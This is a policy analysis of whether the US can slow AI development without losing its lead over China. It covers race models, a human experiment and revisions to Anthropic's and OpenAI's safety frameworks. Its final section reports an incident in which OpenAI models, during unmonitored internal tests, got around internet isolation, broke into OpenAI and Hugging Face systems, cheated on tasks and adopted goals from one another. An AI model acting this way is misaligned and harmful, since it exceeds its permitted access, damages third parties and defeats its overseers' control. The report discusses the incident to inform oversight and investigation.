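The newsletter ChinaTalk examines what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down, and compares two policies. Under one, the government limits the compute used for research or the use of AI to automate it. Under the other, companies develop models as fast as before but test them for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk does not count delayed releases as pacing, since capabilities inside the companies grow just as fast.

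Restricting research shrinks the American lead because American models improve more slowly while Chinese compute continues to grow. According to ChinaTalk, it probably would not eliminate the lead. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect. Chinese companies would also have fewer new American models to learn from.

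Delaying releases works differently, and its effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. Suppose American companies release their models two months after finishing them, and the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best released one. China is then nine months behind the best model inside an American company. Now suppose American companies wait another six months before each release. If Chinese developers don't need American models, they stay nine months behind the unreleased models but end up only one month behind the public ones. If they rely heavily on American models, they fall further behind the unreleased ones, perhaps to the 13 months that IFP expects without distillation.

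So delaying releases need not reduce the real lead and might increase it. But it would make China look closer, because most people can compare only the models they can use. American customers would have older models, and their suppliers would earn less, although ChinaTalk does not expect all of the lost business to go to Chinese companies.

Delaying releases also leaves much of the problem Amodei describes unsolved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack. A delay also would not stop a company from using its unreleased models to build better ones. Delays give defenders more time to prepare for what a public model can do, while a limit on research reduces the danger inside the laboratory. The two policies could be used together, and the delay might recover some of the lead lost by limiting research.

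### What each halving of compute would cost

IFP estimates that 16 times the compute is worth 13 months of lead, or 3.25 months per doubling. As an illustration, suppose this rate holds at every ratio. Each time American laboratories halve their compute while China's stays the same, they would lose about 3.25 months of the lead they would have if China could not copy them.

| American compute | Ratio to China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation halves the gap |
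|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 3.25 months | 1.6 months |

*An illustration from IFP's two estimates, not a forecast.*

The last column assumes that China gains less from distillation as the gap narrows. If distillation were always worth 6.5 months to China, halving American compute would leave a lead of 3.25 months, and halving it again would eliminate the lead. The first halving therefore removes between a quarter and half of the present lead.

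The table's figures also apply only if American compute falls once and then grows as fast as China's. A fixed cap would reduce America's lead much more. If Chinese compute grew fourfold every year while American compute stayed the same, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would halve twice a year, and America would lose 6.5 months of its unaided lead every year. A limit that rises over time, or one set as a share of each company's compute, would avoid this.

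Under Parrack's square-root rule, the delay grows over time. Halving a laboratory's compute reduces its research speed to about 71 percent, so it does 3.5 months less research in a year. That is close to the 3.25 months in the table, but the laboratory loses another 3.5 months in the second year, for a total of seven. The two calculations differ because a company uses compute both to train its next model, which affects how good that model is, and to run experiments, which affect how quickly its methods improve. A cap on training could delay a company by a fixed number of months, whereas the delay from a cap on experiments would grow the longer the cap lasted.

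### Pooled compute, failed controls and faster research

Parrack considers three objections: that China could pool its compute while American companies can't, that export controls could fail, and that the United States could lose its lead by accident.

If China pooled its compute, the leading American laboratory's advantage would shrink, because America's compute is divided among competing companies. If the United States had 90 units and China 10, and the largest American laboratory had a fifth of the American total, it would have 18. At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one, its leading Chinese counterpart would have about five. Combining all of China's compute in a single project would reduce the American laboratory's compute advantage to 1.8 to one, and its speed advantage from 1.9 to about 1.3. Parrack answers in part that an American laboratory could match half of China's compute with a small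 fraction of its own. In this example it would take 28 percent, which is feasible but not small. A combined Chinese project would also have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers. The United States could respond by letting its laboratories cooperate, but this would need the same kind of antitrust waiver as Amodei's second step.

A failure of export controls would be worse, because it would shrink the compute advantage that lets the United States slow down and still stay ahead. If China doubled its compute with imported chips while American laboratories halved theirs, the compute ratio in the illustration would fall from 16 to four, and the unaided lead would fall from 13 months to 6.5. Either change alone would shorten the lead by only 3.25 months. Export controls therefore matter more during a slowdown than when American laboratories are working at full speed.

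They also affect how long a slowdown could last. With mediocre enforcement, China may be able to make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. Strict enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. A slowdown of a year or two starting now would end before either date, but one of five years might not. *Why America Wins* accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI doesn't start rapidly accelerating its own development until the 2030s.

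The US could lose its lead by accident, mainly because the gap is hard to measure. Estimates can be wrong by several months, so a government that tried to use all seven months of its lead could discover too late that it had only four. It could keep some of the lead in reserve and decide in advance at what gap it would lift the limits. Parrack's fallback argument is that America would still have nine times China's compute if the models were equal. That would help in a contest between similar models, but would be less reassuring if the Chinese model could do something American ones could not.

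All of these calculations become less reliable if AI greatly speeds up AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, links growth in compute to growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, assuming that progress depends on compute and not on the supply of researchers. The model excludes the possibility that AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. If that happened, limiting compute would slow progress less than the model predicts.

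Faster progress would also make each month of a lead matter more. If AI advanced three times as fast, a seven-month lead would put the two countries' models as far apart as a 21-month lead would today. America has more chips, so it could run more automated AI researchers, and its advantage would probably grow. If only America limited automated research, it would give up this gain when it was largest, and a Chinese company could start the same process later with fewer chips. But people are also most likely to lose control of the systems during this period, so the reasons for and against slowing down would both get stronger.

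### Slower research without lower investment

IFP researchers want companies to move resources away from the riskiest research once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Pacing does not require anyone to spend less, and the money, the chips and most of the researchers would stay in the industry. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that even this shift would do more good than harm, partly because the government might implement it badly.

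This makes pacing easier to reverse than a cut in investment. When the limits end, a laboratory that has lent half its research chips to customers can take them back, although it can't recover the experiments it missed. After a cut in investment, laboratories have to order the chips they never bought and find electricity for them, and universities that stopped training researchers need years to train new ones.

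Pacing could still reduce investment. Investors pay for data centres because they expect better models to bring in more revenue, and some might stop if the government limited progress. America's compute advantage would then shrink, weakening the argument that it can slow down without losing its lead. Subsidies or government contracts for safety research could replace some of the lost investment, but a government that doubts the need for pacing is unlikely to pay for them.

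The argument that the US can slow down without losing its lead therefore depends on continued investment, effective export controls and a slowdown short enough to end before China can make its own chips in large numbers. It also holds only if Chinese progress depends on American models about as much as IFP estimates, which is difficult to check while American companies keep releasing them. Delaying a few releases would test the estimate with fairly little sacrifice. If Chinese models improved more slowly over the following months, American companies could slow down for longer without losing the lead. If they didn't, Washington would have learned this without giving up any research.

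## Formal models of an AI race, and an experiment

The Forethought and IFP estimates treat the American lead as a number of months that the United States can use up. They leave out how each side might react as the gap changes. A country might test its models less if it sees its rival catching up, or take risks it would otherwise avoid if it falls behind. Researchers study such reactions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

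We can use formal models of an AI race to check whether a conclusion, such as that a larger lead makes a race safer, follows from its assumptions. The modellers choose the input numbers, so the results aren't estimates of how likely an AI disaster is.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

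A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The trailing team then compares two payoffs:

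- If it cuts its safety just enough to win, it can expect a payoff of almost s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e).

A rival gains by cutting safety when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't provoke this, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 minus that level.

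| Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

*Calculated from the rule in Armstrong and colleagues.*

In the third row, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the trailing team would have to go below 0.2 to win, for a payoff of just under 0.2. If it let the leader win, its payoff would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it has no reason to cut corners. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the trailing team could win with a safety level of almost 0.3. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.25, so it would cut corners.

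A lead of 1 in this model equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. To apply the model to real laboratories, we would need to know how many months full precautions take. Suppose, for example, that they take 12 months and the leader is seven months ahead, roughly the average American lead on Epoch AI's index. The lead, Δ, is then 7/12, or 0.58. The chance of disaster is 42 percent with enmity at 1, while the leader can take full precautions with enmity at 0.5. If full precautions take 24 months, the chance of disaster is 71 percent with enmity at 1 and 42 percent with enmity at 0.5.

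Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead matches the model's result when enmity is e = 1, where the leader's safety equals its lead. At lower enmity the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because the trailing side would rather let the leader win safely than win by being reckless.

### Does it matter which country leads?

In the basic model, the chance of a disaster depends only on the size of the gap between the two teams and on their enmity, not on which team leads. A large Chinese lead would therefore be as safe as an equally large American one, and the danger would be greatest when the two countries were level. The model includes the harm of losing to a rival in each team's payoff, but it doesn't cover whether the world should prefer one winner to the other.

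The symmetry follows partly from the assumption that both teams have the same enmity. If their enmities differ, the calculation above uses only the trailing team's, because that team decides whether to gamble. Suppose one country has an enmity of 1, the other has 0.5, and the lead is 0.3. The chance of disaster is 70 percent if the country with the higher enmity is behind, and 40 percent if it is ahead. In this version, the risk is lower when the country that would mind losing more is ahead, but nobody has measured which country that is.

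The rule also assumes that the leader judges its rival correctly. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, but the leader wrongly expects its rival to abandon all precautions. To stay ahead, the leader reduces its own safety from 0.4 to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. American intelligence made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles in 1960, when it expected a crash programme that did not exist.

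Policies meant to extend a lead can therefore reduce safety if they also increase enmity. If export controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised the rival's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Selling chips to the rival would narrow the lead, which would reduce safety in this model unless the trade also reduced enmity by at least the same proportion. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger in practice.

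### More information and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also found that races can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other. They compared full information with a case where each team knows only its own capability, and a case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

In the last case, there are n teams, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. The teams are identical, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that is more than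 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With full information, the key quantity is the expected gap between the best two teams, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. The gap is a third of the whole range for two teams and a sixth for five, so a close finish is more likely when there are more teams.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
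| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

*Chance of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues.*

A team that knows its rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't react to a close race, and this case is always the safest. The risk can be higher either when each team knows only its own capability or when every team knows all of them. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both teams know both.

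The result on the number of teams also has an exception. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two. In most other cases, merging teams reduces the danger. That gives some support for letting American laboratories cooperate, as Amodei wants, but a merged Chinese project could also narrow the gap between the countries.

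Today's race is closer to the case of full information, because anyone can test the AI models that companies release. That isn't a reason for governments to stop testing them. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, but the teams in their formal model can't make agreements at all. Information about a rival's safety practices also differs from information about its capability, and the formal model doesn't cover what happens when teams can check each other's precautions before the race ends.

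### When the trailing side gambles

In the Armstrong model, a team that is far enough behind adds no risk, because the leader can take every precaution and still win. This result depends on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins. In reality, a trailing country might deploy a weaker system early and win by luck.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), allows for this. In its model, two states compete for a military or political advantage from a new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology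 is completely safe.

A simplified calculation shows when the trailing state gambles. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, and losing is e times as bad for it as a disaster. If it deploys now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 70 percent chance of losing anyway. Deploying is the better choice if e is greater than about 0.33. If its chance of winning is only 2 percent and the risk of disaster is the same, e must be greater than about 0.83. A state with weak technology therefore tends to wait, while one with fairly good technology and a strong fear of losing is tempted to gamble.

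If the trailing state catches up, it can deploy equally powerful technology more safely because it now understands the technology better. Its risk of causing a disaster might fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls when a capable, highly adversarial trailing state catches up. If the two states are only moderately adversarial or the trailing state is weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous, since the trailing state would otherwise have waited.

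This is the main qualification to the idea that a bigger lead is safer. Chinese models are useful for cyberattacks and other military purposes, so China may already count as a capable laggard. If its leaders also came to believe that an American victory would be permanent, an American lead of several months could be more dangerous than a tie. A much larger lead might be safer again, because China would have little chance of winning even if it gambled, but the lead would have to pass through the dangerous range first.

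The leader can react to a desperate rival by taking more risk itself, because winning quickly ends the race before the rival can cause a disaster. The side in front therefore won't necessarily be the careful one. Stafford and colleagues compare the leader's choice to a preventive attack, where a country fights now because it expects its position to get worse.

Modest improvements in safety could also make a race more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version a state can deploy carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy their most powerful version. If it is above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use only the weaker, safer version. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore increase the overall danger, because both states would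 then deploy their most powerful version. Larger improvements would still help. Safety research is more clearly useful when enmity is high, because the states may already be deploying their riskiest systems.

In the paper's model, knowledge grows at a fixed rate however much a state spends, so the model can't show what happens if one country cuts its research budget. Another limit is that when several outcomes are possible, the authors focus on the one with the least risk. They warn against concluding that other countries should help the laggard or the leader, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In both their model and Armstrong's, lower enmity never increases the risk.

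### Gan's model of competing laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper from November, Gan (2026) asks how much more slowly companies would develop AI under a common rule than in a race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

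Going slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer with models that are already dangerous. On the paper's assumptions, the benefit of the extra research time usually outweighs the harm of the longer exposure.

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
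| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

*Rounded figures from Gan.*

In the last row, laboratories can finish the work with only 0.06 percent of their compute because the paper assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months, they have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start.

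The row with a delay of at most a year is the most relevant to the debate about pacing, because Amodei wants an extra year or two. On these assumptions, an extra year reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. That is a large improvement, but most of the reduction possible with no limit on the delay takes several more years, and a seven-month lead is too short for that.

### Where the numbers come from

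Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which based them on its own judgement. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half their compute for capability research, and adjusted the value of arriving first until that was the share they would choose. The first row of the table is therefore an input to the model, not a prediction. The figures for the common rule are results, but they depend on another assumption, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

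If the starting figure is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still reduces it, to 3.8 percent, but the benefit is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model stops working as intended if the starting figure is below about 12 percent or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because laboratories would then not choose the assumed racing speed, however much winning is worth.

In this model, competition can offset part of a safety improvement. If every laboratory has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing laboratories respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model either, because it provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own speed.

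Laboratories race so hard because two incentives reinforce each other. A laboratory that moves faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because two other laboratories share the loss. It would accept another month of delay only if that month reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while the industry as a whole would accept a month that reduced it by only 0.25 points. Most of this difference arises because delay can lose a laboratory the prize, but some company wins it whenever AI arrives.

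Restraint by one laboratory lowers the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one of three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a common rule achieves.

The model is harder to apply to the United States and China because they differ from its three laboratories in several ways. The laboratories start level with the same compute, so the model has no leader or laggard. They compete for profit, and a losing company still has a valuable business. A government may fear losing a war or its independence, and it may also care about its citizens' lives, which don't enter the laboratories' calculation. Companies also have a government that could enforce a common rule on them, while no authority can do that for Washington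 and Beijing.

According to the paper's result on open source, if every laboratory immediately published its findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This result leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the findings. An American rule requiring publication might slow the race among American companies while giving Chinese companies a better way to learn from them than distillation. If China published everything too, the competition to build better models could weaken, but the country with more chips could still use those models on a larger scale.

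According to Gan, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Gan's laboratories race even at a 75 percent chance of catastrophe because Gan fixes each laboratory's pace for the whole period, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what has happened so far.

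Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. When firms are trying to restrain each other over time, each needs to see whether the other is holding back. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest, but they modeled a single race without agreements, where knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners. The value of openness between the United States and China therefore depends partly on whether they are trying to reach an agreement.

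### An experiment with 338 people

Models assume that people respond to incentives in a consistent way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and told them each represented a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

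In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

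Playing Unsafe created a risk of losing everything. The researchers set a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent risk. The risk applied only to players who won or tied, and one player losing everything didn't hurt the opponent.

The researchers registered their main hypotheses before seeing the data. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected people's choices to depend on their attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and those who preferred riskier gambles didn't play Unsafe more often.

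The design may explain the first failure. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe gets nine points plus half the prize, or 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60 percent, or 99 if it is 90 percent. So a little Unsafe play could be very profitable, and raising the maximum risk from 60 percent to 90 percent, the highest level, hardly changed that.

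After seeing the first results, the researchers added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Players in that version chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. The difference is barely statistically significant in a comparison of players' averages, and it is not significant in the main regression, which accounts for the influence two players in the same race have on each other. The researchers also ran the three versions on different dates and with different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the version with the lowest risk and 23 percent in the one with a maximum of 60 percent. The regression adjusts for nationality, but other differences between the groups could remain.

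### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's title is based on exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not commit to testing. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent just had. In the most detailed regression, if a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

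Some of this apparent copying could come from differences between pairs. If two aggressive people are paired, both will often play Unsafe, and each will seem to follow the other. The researchers had also planned a different kind of regression that gives each pair its own starting level. In that regression, the estimated effect of the opponent's move is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057, when it should be below 0.05).

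The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value for this effect was 0.048 in one version of the main regression and 0.113 in another; the two differed only in whether they included the player's first move. In the regression planned in advance, it was 0.064.

The pattern also doesn't hold in every situation. The same estimates imply that when players had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Being ahead also went with more Unsafe play in a simpler regression that averages over all situations, though that estimate was too uncertain to mean much. This may be because people who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. These data therefore don't establish that falling behind drives unsafe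 development.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings were exploratory and that the regression can't show how one move affects the next. They also built a model in which players adopt strategies that have worked for others. It roughly reproduces how often people chose Unsafe at each risk level, but it fits best when success barely affects which strategies players adopt, so it only weakly supports the idea that competition produced the behaviour. A new experiment that registered the two patterns in advance would be a better test, especially if the researchers randomly assigned some players to start behind.

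In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and AI companies. Races often destabilised the game's world. Players also negotiated international agreements, but these did not always hold. Such games allow for bargaining, espionage and misunderstandings, which the mathematical models mostly leave out. But the designers decide how dangerous AI is and how well agreements work, and the findings rest on facilitators' observations rather than a controlled comparison.

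### What this says about governments

The experiment provides a little evidence about how people react to a competitor and almost none about how governments weigh a catastrophe. Its players were anonymous, could not talk to each other and could lose only their earnings from the game, at most a few pounds. A government has advisers, intelligence agencies and rival departments, and its mistakes can kill people in other countries. Groups may be more careful than individuals, or they may exaggerate a threat because some of their members benefit, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles.

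The tendency to copy an opponent's unsafe move still matters, because governments have a reason to do it too. If China shortened its safety tests, American companies would ask Washington to let them shorten theirs. A player who copies the opponent's last move also returns to Safe when the opponent does, so visible American restraint could encourage Chinese restraint. But the experiment doesn't show how often governments would respond this way, and a country that is behind could also use the time to catch up.

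The formal models are more helpful in identifying which facts matter. We would need to know how many months good safety work takes compared with the lead, whether China could win by deploying a weaker system early, and how bad each government thinks losing would be. Researchers can estimate the first from the laboratories' experience and the second from tests of Chinese AI models, though military systems would be harder to assess.

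For the third, we mostly have public statements. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China took the lead implies an American enmity close to 1. The Brookings view that the United States can be secure without being the uncontested leader implies a much lower value. While America is ahead, however, Beijing's fear of losing matters more in both the Armstrong model and the one by Stafford and colleagues, because China is the side that must decide whether to gamble. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he also tells Chinese leaders that they could lose a great deal by being careful.

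## Safety commitments under competition at American AI companies

In formal models of an AI race, developers take fewer precautions when they fear losing. This is hard to check against real companies, which rarely publish the decisions in which they chose between safety and speed. But many publish safety frameworks, rules about the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed theirs to account for less careful competitors. Yet in the second half of 2026, several companies stopped training or held back a model despite the competition.

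### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic promised to pause training and release if the safeguards were not ready in time. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company later widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

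Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the general promise.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless a competitor is passing the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safeguards |
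| Theft of model weights by foreign states | Anthropic would protect against it at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A full safety argument once a model can replace a junior researcher | A recommended safety argument once a model can double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress |

*Compiled from Anthropic and from Williams and Freund.*

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, such as the filters that block help with biological weapons. The change affects later models. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if its competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

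The promise about being ahead applies only while the company is ahead, and only to models that could double the pace of AI progress. It resembles Amodei's view that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, applied to a single company. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models are dangerous too, it has to explain how that affected its decision. These reports could eventually provide better evidence about competition than the frameworks do, though Anthropic writes them itself.

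### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, so it was preparing for a possible problem.

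In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on practical difficulties. Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the need for safeguards that no company could achieve alone. RAND considers it currently impossible to protect model weights against the most capable governments.

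Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, says he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion could have forced Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's risk assessments less honest.

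Other statements from Anthropic emphasize competition. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

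The policy's design flaws and competition are hard to separate as causes of the change. Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights from governments could require pausing for years. A company without rivals could have paused and lost some revenue, but Anthropic expected to fall behind. Competition was probably a major cause, even if the old policy also had flaws that a company without rivals would have wanted to fix. But some caution is sensible, because a company that breaks a promise has a reason to blame its competitors.

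Under one of the changes, Anthropic no longer promises on its own to protect future models from theft by foreign governments, which could also weaken America's position against China.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of dangerous capability, without comparable safeguards. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a kind of risk with no real precedent.

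OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

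Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a competitor releases a model that stops only 60. Under the last condition, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 61. It would also have to argue that the 34 additional successful attempts hardly mattered, perhaps because attackers could already use the competitor's model.

If both companies followed this rule, they could not keep undercutting each other, because the one with weaker safeguards would not be allowed to relax them. But a third company without such a rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards. The clause therefore only partly protects against the race to the bottom that OpenAI wants to avoid.

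OpenAI did not mention using the clause in either of its long public statements in August 2026. The clause is evidence that the company planned for pressure from competitors, but not that it has lowered a safeguard in response.

### What caused the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blames the models' behaviour, missing safeguards and its own slow response. The models cheated, kept working on tasks they could not solve and adopted goals from one another.

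OpenAI had not given these tests all the protections it uses for customers. It monitored the reasoning of many models for signs of trouble, but not in these tests. It thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how serious it was.

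OpenAI attributes the incident partly to poor safeguards and does not mention haste. That does not rule haste out, since a company has little reason to volunteer that it was in a hurry. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They studied only what the models did, so the investigation could not show why managers had left the tests unmonitored.

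METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would also need schedules, budgets and internal messages about release dates to check for haste.

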